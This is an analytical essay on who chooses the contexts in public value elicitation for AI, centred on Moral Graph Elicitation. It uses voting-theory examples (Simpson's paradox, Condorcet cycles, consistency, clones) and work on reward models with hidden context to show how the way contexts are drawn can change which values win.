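# Who draws the contexts: agenda-setting power in eliciting values for AI

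## What a context is in value elicitation, and who sets it

Value elicitation means asking people, by interview, survey or vote, what an AI should care about when it acts. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide how their models respond to questions people disagree about, and usually a team inside the company makes that decision. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Elicitation gives the public part of that decision. The main argument for it is legitimacy, because people who had no part in shaping a model have little reason to accept it when it refuses a request or pushes back. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023)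 that such a model would look like the work of "a small AI-making elite".

Elicitation also gathers information that the most common training methods do not. Those methods record which of two answers a person prefers, on the assumption that preferences are values in concrete form. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly doubt this assumption.

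A chatbot can face too many situations for anyone to ask about each one. A *scenario* is a single situation, such as a particular user's question. A *context* is a description that groups scenarios so that one judgement about values applies to all of them. For example, "When advising someone in distress" is a context that covers scenarios such as advising a bereaved parent or a student who has just failed an exam.

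Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that much disagreement about values arises because people live in different circumstances, one in a city and another in a small town, one single and another in a family of twelve. Averaging their answers discards what each knows about which values work where. Medicine and parenting each have their own values, such as informed consent in medicine, and a short list of general principles covers neither well. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral judgements can violate the weak Pareto principle, the very mild requirement that if everyone ranks one option above another, the group should too. The result is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup of a dataset reverses when the subgroups are combined. This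 is a good reason to keep contexts separate, but if ignoring contexts can change the outcome, so can the choice of contexts.

Agenda-setting power is the ability to affect a collective decision by fixing the questions, their units and their order, without changing anyone's vote. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", because whoever settles what a political fight is about largely determines who joins it and which side is larger. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to studies that measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that a group also has power when it can keep issues that might hurt it from reaching a decision, and that a researcher who examines only the recorded votes will miss this.

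The units of value elicitation are contexts, and somebody has to choose them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about preferences. It argues that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so anyone who wants to learn a person's values must choose a tiny subset to ask about, which requires some prior view of what values are. In value elicitation, the *designers* choose the contexts. They are the people who plan and run a process, including those who write the prompts for any language model it uses. Designers have this power even when they have no bad intentions, and they cannot avoid having it.

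### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed a process called Moral Graph Elicitation and tried it on 500 Americans. It produces a *moral graph*, a network of short value statements in which each link means that people judged one value wiser than another in a given context. Every link is labeled with its context, so we can go through the process and see who set each context's boundaries.

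The designers first chose three deliberately divisive scenarios: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do; the parent of a ten-year-old who sits at the computer instead of doing homework asks how to make the child behave; and a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Each participant picked one of the three and could not propose another, so the designers had set the broadest limit on the process, which parts of life it would cover, before any participant arrived.

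A chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, next interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in replying to the user. Most people answer such a question with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot could then ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone the participant admires. The interview was meant to identify what Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies, the things a person attends to when making a choice. Only some of these count as values. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimate conversation relates to something the person cherishes.

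The model drafted a *values card* from the interview, a short written statement of what a person attends to when acting on a value. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and openings for guiding the user towards a passion. Participants could ask for changes until the card suited them. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

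Many people arrive at much the same value in different words, so the process removes duplicates. Software converts the text of each new card into numbers to find the most similar existing cards, and a language model then decides whether any of them is the same value. Two cards match if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things, the writer of one would feel that the other fully captures their concern, both have roughly the same level of detail, and both writers would put any remaining difference down to an oversight. When there was a match, the participant saw the older card and said how well it fitted. Later, 95% said that the card they ended up with represented them well. This step defines the boundaries between values without changing the contexts, but it affects later steps because it determines how many rivals each value has.

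At the next stage, a language model reads a scenario and writes one or more contexts, which are short strings that each name an aspect of the scenario that has moral weight. Examples from the study are "when the user is in distress", "when the user has a decision to make" and "when motivation is an issue". Participants did not propose, edit or choose among these contexts. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the October 2023 report on the same run, mentions that users saw a context only when they voted on a link that already had one.

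Participants read a story about a person whose values changed and vote on whether that person became wiser. To write the story, a model first gathers cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. It then works out what both values in a pair are about and what the second clarifies in the first, and writes a brief first-person account of someone who moved from one to the other. In the published example, the narrator used to believe in discipline, got talking to a friend about astronomy, spent hours reading about it without needing to use force, and concluded that curiosity works better.

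"Wiser" has a technical meaning here. For a person *p*, value *a* is wiser than value *b* in context *c* if, once *p* has learnt to choose by *a*, *p* no longer needs to choose by *b* in *c*. This may be because *a* clarifies what was important about *b*, or because it balances *b* against another concern. Since the definition depends on the context, a vote on which value is wiser is meaningless until someone has specified *c*.

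Software chose three stories for each participant based on how close they were to that participant's own value. Voters then created a link by agreeing, but the published accounts differ on how much agreement this took. In the 2024 paper, a majority is enough. In the earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes discarding a link if a substantial minority thought the movement went the opposite way, or if the answers were too scattered.

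To find a winner in each context, the designers ran PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, and the same holds here for values. In its standard form the score of a value *v* is

score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ score(*u*)/out(*u*)

where the sum runs over every value *u* with a link to *v*, out(*u*) is the number of links leaving *u*, *N* is the number of values, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The point of the sum is that support travels. Suppose one participant votes that *A* is wiser than *B*, and another that *D* is wiser than *A*. The first vote strengthens *A*, and through *A* it also strengthens *D*, which the first participant may never have seen. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everybody for a referral and following the referrals, instead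 of asking everybody to name a candidate.

The choice of algorithm affects which values rank highest. The researchers found 60 conversations about abortion with participants who had had or considered one, and the value these participants most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. The designers see this as a sign that the method brings out expertise. But chains of support depend on which context each link falls under. Both votes in the example with *A*, *B* and *D* concern the same context. If the second vote had carried a different context string, the first would not have helped *D* in a calculation confined to one context.

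The winning card is the *governing value* of its context and guides the AI in every scenario placed there. No participant decides which scenarios those are. When a new conversation begins, a model writes context strings for it, compares them with the strings stored in the graph, and retrieves the winning card from the closest match. It repeats this as the conversation moves on. In a demonstration, one of the researchers played a parent whose child refuses to take prescribed Ritalin, and the system drew its guidance from a graph built on the three original scenarios, none of which mentioned medication. The matching step therefore determines which scenarios a context covers, and it happens after participants have voted.

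Contexts can also overlap. The strings in a moral graph do not form a *partition*, which would put each scenario in exactly one context. A frightened teenager wondering whether to end a pregnancy is both in distress and facing a decision. If those two contexts have different winning values, the answer the teenager gets depends on which string the model writes first or matches best.

The formal definition in the 2024 paper shows where all this leaves the participants. A moral graph is a collection

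*G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*)

of scenarios *S*, contexts *C*, users *U*, values *V* and links (or "edges") *E*, and the elicitation process is a function

MGE: (*S*, *U*) → (*C*, *V*, *E*).

The formula takes scenarios and people as inputs and gives contexts, values and links as outputs. According to a footnote to the definition, a language model generates the contexts from the scenarios, so *C* depends on *S* and on the model, even though the formula makes the contexts look like something the participants produced. By this description, the contexts could stay the same if all 500 participants were replaced. The formula also leaves out the model and its prompts, although a different model, or a prompt asking for broader contexts, would give a different *C* and so possibly different winners.

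Klingefjord (2024) said in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk on the project, that participants reason about where values apply. Participants did consider whether a change of values was wise in a stated context, and could have said no because the context was wrong for it, but they had no way to say that the context was too wide.

### What the 500-person study measured

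The researchers recruited a sample of Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After deduplication, the graph had 85 values and 100 links. It contained one small cycle, in which votes led from one value through others and back to the first, and the designers ignored the links in it.

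This result is remarkably tidy for such contentious topics. The earlier report gives a slightly different tally but the same impression. Of 71 candidate links with enough votes to consider, only two were dropped because people disagreed about the direction. Republicans and Democrats who had favoured different values often agreed that some third value was wiser than either. Among several explanations, Klingefjord and colleagues write that some conflicts between values are illusory because the values apply in different contexts, and that a process that ties values to contexts avoids these conflicts.

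Assigning values to different contexts may often resolve an apparent conflict. A parent can value discipline at bedtime and curiosity in the garden without contradiction. But separating contexts can also hide a real disagreement. If two groups want different things from an AI that is talking to a pregnant teenager, and the process puts one group's value under "distress" and the other's under "decisions", the graph will show two winning values and no conflict. Someone has to judge whether the two situations really differ, and in this study a language model made that judgement when it wrote the context strings. The small number of conflicts in the graph therefore depends partly on the participants and partly on how the contexts were drawn, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

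Each link also received few votes. Three stories each for 500 people makes about 1,500 votes, or about 15 for each of the 100 links, and fewer after accounting for stories that never produced a link. Finer contexts would have spread the same votes over more questions. The designers of such a process therefore have a practical reason to keep contexts broad, whether or not broad contexts are right.

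The main finding is that 89% of participants who were asked said their value had ended up in a fair position. They answered after the process, when they saw their value alongside two neighbours from the graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one that other people had voted less wise. This result is encouraging, and the test was harder than it may look, because many people had to accept a ranking that placed someone else's value above their own. A similar share, 89.1%, felt well represented by the process, which scored better on such questions than two comparison runs on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements.

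None of this tests whether people accept the contexts. To learn that, a researcher has to show them where a context's boundary was drawn and at least one other place it could have been drawn, and nobody in the study saw an alternative. A participant might find it fair that "Igniting Curiosity" ranks above "Inspiring Discipline" when motivation is an issue, and still object to a system that treats a child's refusal to take medicine as a question of motivation. That participant would count as satisfied on the question about a card and its neighbours.

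Summaries of the finding have also made it broader. In the body of the 2024 paper, it concerns one value's position between two neighbours. In the abstract, 89% thought the final moral graph was fair. By 2025, Edelman and colleagues were writing that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair. Few participants can have had a view of the whole output, with its 85 values and 100 links, and the researchers caution that they collected opinions about the graph, not about the behaviour of any model trained on it.

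Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They warn that the stories depend on GPT-4 and that a persuasive story might sway participants, and they say that the size of this effect needs more study. They do not list the same concern about the context strings, which also came from a language model. Elsewhere they say that such models already do a good job of extracting moral contexts from a scenario or a chat, and refer the reader to the section on building the graph. That section describes the stories and the votes but does not measure how well a model draws contexts, and it is hard to see what the model's contexts could be compared with.

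### "Only with fellow Christians"

An appendix to the paper reproduces one full interview, in which a participant tries to set a boundary. The participant chose the abortion scenario and first gave the reply that the researchers' scoring ranked as the most ideological to that question: do what Jesus would want, life is sacred, abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare at college, when they had thought mostly about themselves. Their faith had since matured, they said, and the Bible now guided them in hard decisions. The chatbot turned this into a card titled "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs, and should attend to situations where those beliefs guide decisions and to the consequences of not following them.

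The participant approved of encouraging users in their faith, but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate the participant's own faith. The participant endorsed a value for one group of scenarios and rejected it for another, which in value elicitation is a statement about context.

The chatbot instead replied that the card was specific to the participant's personal values and would not guide interactions with all users. When the participant still refused, it asked whether the card would be right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT alone. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked the participant and accepted the card. The transcript shows no edit to the card after the objection, and the card refers to "the user's religious beliefs", whatever they may be.

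The chatbot's reassurance does not fit the purpose of the exercise. The Meaning Alignment Institute said it wanted one model for Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture, with values that the whole population had helped select. As the participant understood, a card in the moral graph is a candidate for guiding that model's conversations with anyone.

The outcome is easier to defend than the way it came about. A public AI that supports Christians in their faith but declines to do the same for Muslims would strike many people as discriminatory, and designers could reasonably have a rule against contexts that single out a religion. The scenario also happened to feature a Christian girl, so the condition was met within it. But such a rule is a substantive decision about which boundaries are permissible, and participants could have read it and argued with it if someone had announced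 it. No one did, and the condition went unrecorded because the process had a form for recording a value but none for recording where a participant thought the value should stop.

Klingefjord and colleagues discuss the same interview as evidence of robustness to ideology. The card ended up in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the individual's relationship with their faith and conscience. They see the interview as turning a slogan into a value that others can share. The interview supports that reading too, but the value became easy to share partly because it lost the condition its author had put on it.

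### How the making of contexts has changed

The context strings were a late addition. In the design that the Meaning Alignment Institute published in August 2023, two months before its report on the study, participants judged which considerations were wise for a particular prompt, and the graph stored each judgement with that prompt. Grouping came later, when a function would select the parts of the graph that dealt with prompts "morally similar" to a new one. The institute suspected that existing models could judge moral similarity well and that a small amount of human data would confirm this. By October the model was writing context strings before the vote. This was an improvement in one respect, because voters could read the description under which their judgement would be stored. In both versions a language model decided which situations belong together, and the 2024 paper does not report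 the human data that was meant to confirm its judgement.

The researchers also planned to use many more than three scenarios. The 2023 report describes a next run with 100 cases and participants from around the world, at a cost of about $50,000, and the 2024 paper mentions a new, larger moral graph on which the team was already training a model. A list of projects from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the larger graph as synthetic, which in this field means that a model generates the data. This fits Klingefjord's proposal in the grant application, *Wise AI*, to generate synthetic data according to the theories behind the first study, train a model on it, and pay workers to evaluate the result.

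The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* page describes how the model, which came out in 2024, was trained. The training questions were partly collected and partly generated, and a chain of prompts identified the kind of situation the user was in and what deserved attention there. The model marks passages of its answers with the value behind them and a label for the type of choice, such as "forbidden thrills" in a passage on extreme sports. Users can therefore see which context the model has assigned, which the original study did not offer. But the page describes no participants at any stage, so the model now supplied both the contexts and the judgements.

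Nobody seems to have built a second moral graph from a public sample. Edelman and colleagues still used the 500-person study as their worked example when they set out a wider research programme in 2025. The programme, full-stack alignment, aims to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. They argue that this requires "thick models of value", which are representations that commit to some account of what a value is and how values relate. They contrast these with bare preference rankings and with free text, such as a list of principles in ordinary English. They warn that free text leaves a system open to "ideological capture by whoever controls the framing", because nothing in its structure separates a value from a slogan. They present Moral Graph Elicitation as a remedy because a values card has to consist of things a person attends to.

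The argument is persuasive about the cards, but it counts against the contexts, which are the other half of each link. A context in a moral graph is a short piece of free text. The 2024 paper gives four tests for whether two cards express the same value, but none for whether two strings describe the same context. It also sets no rule for how wide a context may be or what should happen when two contexts fit. By the standard Edelman and colleagues apply to lists of principles, contexts are the part of the graph most open to influence by whoever controls the framing.

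More may come to depend on contexts. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. They also suggest that moral graphs might one day guide AI representatives that negotiate on the public's behalf, for example over a large construction project, too quickly for anyone to poll the people affected. Such a representative would have to decide which past judgements apply to a situation that no voter had considered.

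## How the same judgements produce different winners

Two values might guide an AI that helps people make decisions. Value A is to help users work out what matters to them, and value B is to give a clear recommendation. Suppose the designers collect 100 judgements on each of six scenarios. In scenario 1 the user is wondering whether to leave a marriage, and 92 judgements favour A. In scenario 2 the user may give up a career to retrain, and 85 favour A. Scenarios 3 to 6 are about smaller matters: a toddler's car seat, a home broadband plan, an office laptop and the layout of a CV. In each of these, 40 judgements favour A and 60 favour B.

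The value with the most judgements in a context governs every scenario in it. Here are four ways to draw the contexts:

| Contexts | Judgements for A | Scenarios A governs | Judgements that match the governing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any decision" (1–6) | 337 of 600 | All six | 337 |
| "Life-changing decisions" (1, 2) and "everyday choices" (3–6) | 177 of 200; 160 of 400 | Two | 417 |
| "A marriage at stake" (1) and "other decisions" (2–6) | 92 of 100; 245 of 500 | One | 347 |
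| "Home" (1, 3, 4) and "work" (2, 5, 6) | 172 of 300; 165 of 300 | All six | 337 |

Every row uses the same judgements. Three of the rows have two contexts each, but A governs two scenarios, one scenario or all six, depending on the row. The number of contexts therefore matters less here than what goes into them. A designer or a language model could write any of these descriptions in good faith, and the winner in every context in the table has a real majority.

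The people who lose out differ from row to row. When marriage has its own context, B governs the retraining question, although 85 of the 100 people asked chose A. When the contexts are home and work, A governs the choice of a car seat, although a majority of 60 opposed it. These are only four of the 203 ways to group six scenarios into contexts.

One way to choose between them is to prefer the contexts that match more of the judgements, as counted in the last column. Splitting a context can never lower this count, because each part can keep the old winner or switch to a more popular one. The finest split, with one context per scenario, therefore always gets the top score, but it gives the AI no guidance on a scenario that nobody asked about.

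### A limit on shutting out the pooled winner

Value A won the pooled count, but the designers could divide the judgements so that A won only one scenario out of six. They could not have prevented A from winning any, because with two values and majority rule, the pooled winner must win at least one context however the judgements are divided.

To prove this, suppose that A wins the pooled count but no context. Let context *k* contain *n*ₖ judgements, of which *a*ₖ are for A. If A fails to win context *k*, then

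*a*ₖ ≤ *n*ₖ/2.

This holds for every context, and each judgement belongs to exactly one context, so adding the inequalities shows that the sum of the *a*ₖ is at most half of all the judgements. But A won the pooled count, so this sum is more than half, which is a contradiction.

Designers who prefer B can therefore get it into five of the six scenarios but not the sixth. Value B has no such protection, because a value that loses the pooled count can lose in every context, as it does in "home" and "work".

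The limit also holds only when there are exactly two values, and a moral graph can hold dozens. Suppose 100 people in one context split 45 for A, 50 for B and 5 for a third value, C, and 100 people in another split 45 for A, 5 for B and 50 for C. If the value with the most votes wins, A loses in both contexts but wins when the votes are pooled, with 90 against 55 each for B and C.

The limit can fail when contexts overlap, even with only two values. If support for A in three scenarios is 60, 60 and 35 out of 100, A has a pooled majority of 155 out of 300. But if one context covers the first and third scenarios and another covers the second and third, the third scenario counts twice, and A loses both contexts with 95 out of 200 in each. The context strings in a moral graph can overlap in this way, so the limit does not apply to them.

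### Cycles, and what survives a merger

Merging contexts can also leave no winner. Suppose there are three contexts, and 100 different people in each rank three values. Everyone in the first context ranks them A, B, C, everyone in the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone in the third ranks them C, A, B. Each context has a unanimous winner, but after a merger, 200 of the 300 people prefer A to B, 200 prefer B to C, and 200 prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Any method that must name one winner has to overrule the two-thirds majority who prefer another value. An alternative is to choose at random with a method the paper describes, a maximal lottery, which would give each value a one-third chance.

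Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles in a moral graph to arise on questions about power, where one side can win only if another loses. They suggest giving the groups separate personalised models or settling the question by another method, such as a vote. But in the example above, nobody disagrees with anyone else in the same context. The cycle arises only because the context is too wide, and splitting the context would remove it. The one small cycle in their own study, whose links they ignored, could have had either cause.

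When contexts might merge, the relevant condition on a voting rule is consistency, which voting theorists also call reinforcement. If two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, exactly those winners should win when the groups vote together. A value that wins both "distress" and "grief" should therefore still win if the designers combine them. H. Peyton Young proved the main theorem about consistency in 1975, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) restates it. The theorem concerns rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and that let a large enough group outweigh a small one. Among these, the consistent rules are exactly the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. Counting first choices is a scoring rule, and so is the Borda count, which with three candidates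 gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

Scoring rules sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, and rules that always elect such a candidate are never consistent. Brandt and colleagues give a short proof with nine voters. Six of them form a cycle, two each with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The rule has to elect one of the three candidates, say A. The other three voters rank the candidates A-C-B, A-C-B and C-A-B, so A is their Condorcet winner and the rule elects A again. A consistent rule would then elect A when all nine vote together, but C now beats both A and B by five to four, so the rule has to elect C. If the rule had elected B or C for the first group, relabelling the candidates would produce the same problem. With a computer search, Brandt and colleagues found that eight is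 the smallest number of voters for which consistency conflicts with always electing the Condorcet winner.

In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) showed that Kemeny's rule satisfies both Condorcet's principle and consistency, suitably interpreted. The rule chooses the whole ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences. Its consistency applies to whole rankings, so if two groups share a winner but their rankings differ further down, that candidate may not win when the groups are combined.

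PageRank, which picks the winners in Moral Graph Elicitation, is not a scoring rule in Young's sense, and it fails the condition too. Suppose that in each of two contexts, people judge A wiser than the same three values. In the first context they also judge C wiser than two other values. In the second they judge B wiser than C and wiser than one more value. Let a value with no incoming links score 1, and let *d* be 0.85. A scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 in both contexts. Its closest rival has two incoming links and scores 2.7, so A wins both. If the contexts are merged, A still scores 3.55, but C now passes the support it gained in the first context to B, whose score rises to 1 + 0.85 × (2.7 + 1), or about 4.15. B therefore wins the merged context, although A won both parts. The result depends on where the boundary is drawn because PageRank passes support from one value to another, which is why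 the designers chose it.

### Endorsement rates and averages

Some processes do not compare values head to head. They show each values card to some of the participants and record the share who endorse it. This leaves room for the reversal known as Simpson's paradox. For example:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
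| Value B | 300 of 400 (75%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |

A leads B by five points in each context but trails by 25 when the contexts are pooled. This happens because people endorse both values more readily in context 1, where B was mostly shown, while A was mostly shown in context 2. The proof about pooled winners does not apply here, because A and B no longer share a single set of judgements.

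In practice, some options are normally shown more often than others. In one step of the moral graph study, participants picked the cards they thought wise for their scenario. The software drew up a shortlist of the newest cards and those with the highest endorsement rates, then showed each participant the six closest to their own value. Klingefjord and colleagues used this step to test whether values carry over to new situations. Participants endorsed cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other scenarios 38.3% of the time, which the researchers took as good evidence that values do carry over. It is some evidence, but the software chose which cards each participant saw, and opposite differences within the three scenarios could cancel out in the pooled rates.

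In *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list 27 possible combinations of comparisons in two groups and in the whole. In four of them, a preference that both groups share disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether to act on the separate results for each group or the pooled results. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue that the same data can call for either, depending on the question and on information outside the data. They also show that the paradox can come and go indefinitely as more data arrive, so a larger sample may not settle which results to use.

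Value elicitation is usually meant to establish what the AI should do in a given context, which favours the split table. Designers who want one value for everything need a pooled figure, but they can at least correct for how unevenly the cards were shown. If each card were shown 250 times in each context and the rates stayed the same, A would lead by 55% to 50%.

Averages of scores have a similar weakness, even when everyone sees everything. Suppose designers score two models, M and N, on how well they follow the governing values in health and money. M scores 0.8 on health and 0.5 on money, and N scores 0.6 and 0.7. On a test with 700 health prompts and 300 money prompts, M wins by 0.71 to 0.63. With 300 health prompts and 700 money prompts, N wins by 0.67 to 0.59. M leads whenever health makes up more than half of the test. OpenAI's CoVal, which scores answers against criteria from members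 of the public, also depends on its mix of prompts.

Weighting the domains by how often real users ask about them is defensible, but it gives rare and serious situations very little weight. Giving each domain equal weight makes the result depend on how many domains the designers have named.

### When nobody records the context

So far the designers have known which context each judgement came from, but in much of AI training they do not. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's choices between answers to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be who the person is,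 how they understood the question, or which instructions they had.

They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by a Borda count across all the hidden contexts. The Borda count of an answer *a* is its average win rate,

BC(*a*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ *p*(*a*, *b*),

where *A* is the set of answers, the sum runs over every answer *b* in it, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of all comparisons, whatever their context, in which *a* beats *b*. This gives the same order as the points version.

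Standard training assumes that the probability of *a* beating *b* depends only on the gap between their scores, and finds the scores that best fit the comparisons. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its win rate in the data. An answer with a higher score must have a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores rank answers by their win rates in the data. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also stress that the result is idealised, because it assumes unlimited comparisons and lets every answer have its own score, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from a small sample.

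Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10. An answer that mentions the grant then benefits the average user by 1.2 units. But it wins only 20% of comparisons with an answer that leaves the grant out, so training pushes the chatbot to leave it out. Splitting the comparisons by income would have produced two winners, one for each group. This does not make the Borda count a bad rule in general, since a method that gives more weight to strong feelings could, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, end up catering to extremists.

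The researchers also tested what happens when data from two known contexts is combined without labels. They used a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The combined model was much better than the harmlessness model at recognising helpful answers, but no participant had chosen this compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

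This kind of merger has measurable effects. The researchers built a second type of reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. For one version of the model, the figure was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. A low figure is a sign that relevant context is missing, but it isn't enough to identify that context or decide where its boundary should go.

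The obvious remedy is to write the context down. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that people judging the same pair of answers may agree only about 65% of the time, and argue that unstated context is one cause. They made over 20,000 examples where changing the context reverses the preferred answer. An essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza may need nutritional facts for a student in a nutrition class, but may need to cover the economics of the food industry for someone else. They treat an answer's overall worth as the average of its worth in each context, weighted by how likely that context is given the prompt.

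Pitis and colleagues then show that the error in such an estimate is at most the error in judging answers within a context plus the error in working out which context applies. With no contexts, the second error vanishes, but the first can be large. At the other extreme, a context could read "the preferred answer is this one", which makes judging trivial and makes choosing the context the whole problem. In their experiments, models predicted preferences better from specific criteria than from a description of a scenario, and better from a scenario than from a general profile of the user. This is evidence for narrow contexts, provided somebody can reliably tell which one applies.

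### Duplicates

The Borda count has another weakness, which matters when software generates the options. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B. The 60 rank the options A, B, B′ and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B′ gets 40, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

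Voting theorists call B′ a clone. A rule is independent of clones, a condition Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, if adding clones cannot affect its result. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extended the idea to near-copies, since a language model often writes the same answer in several ways. They required that adding a near-copy barely change any answer's score, and proved that the standard training method fails this test. In a demonstration, they trained reward models to judge descriptions of Paris, using a language model to play three types of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance scored highest at first, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The demonstration used one prompt and simulated people, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show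 how common the problem is.

The proposed remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the set, so that similar answers share influence. With these weights, adding the near-copies in the Paris test hardly changed the scores.

Any remedy has limits. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that if a voting rule follows the majority when there are two options, removing a near-clone can change its winner, however close to perfect the clone is. This does not contradict Procaccia and colleagues, who ask only that the scores stay nearly the same, because a tiny change in scores can still decide a close contest.

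Contexts can have clones too. A language model might write "when the user is in distress" for one scenario and "when the user is upset" for another. If the designers average over contexts, distress counts twice. Models M and N tie at 0.65 when health and money have equal weight. If the list includes health twice under different names, M wins by 0.70 to 0.63. If it includes money twice, N wins by 0.67 to 0.60.

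Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study this problem for benchmarks, the collections of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. They want similar tasks to share weight, so that adding another version of an old task does little to favour the models that are good at it. They criticise the weights that Procaccia and colleagues use, because two nearly identical items can get very different shares. In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, an item's weight drops from 0.375 to 0.025 when a near-copy is added, and the copy gets 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct smoother weights, but they show that three reasonable demands conflict. Items in symmetrical positions should have equal weight, near-copies should have nearly equal weight, and a group of near-copies should together weigh about as much as the original did. They relax the third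 demand.

All these methods start from a measure of how similar two items are, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that measure to whoever runs the benchmark. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about answers, noting that with the weights designers don't have to find duplicates but must decide what counts as close. For contexts, deciding whether "distress" and "upset" are close enough to share a weight is nearly the same as deciding whether they are one context. Clone-robust weights would make it harder to tilt a result by listing the same context many times. Designers would still draw the contexts, though outsiders could at least inspect the similarity measure if it were published.

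### Too few votes

Duplicated contexts also divide the votes. If the language model in the moral graph study had written two strings for the same context, a typical link with about 15 votes would have become two links with seven or eight votes each.

Majorities are less reliable when few people vote. If 60% of the public would judge value A wiser than value B, the majority in a random sample of 100 people will still favour B about 2% of the time. With 15 votes this happens about 21% of the time, with five about 32%, and with three about 35%. Splitting one context into five can therefore change the winner in several of them by chance, even if the public holds the same view in all five.

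Designers can guard against this by ignoring links with too few votes, but then the split can remove a link entirely. If the minimum is ten votes, a link with 15 passes, but if it is split into three links with five votes each, all three fail, even if the voters were unanimous. Under PageRank, losing a link also affects other values, because support can no longer pass through it. A value can drop from first place because a context further down the chain was too narrow to collect enough votes.

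A gap in the graph is then hard to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of the total, and they defend these gaps as room for the model to use its own discretion where people disagree. But a gap caused by too few votes gives the model the same discretion where people might well have agreed. A reader would need the vote counts for each link to know which kind of gap it is.

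## What voting theory shows about control of the agenda

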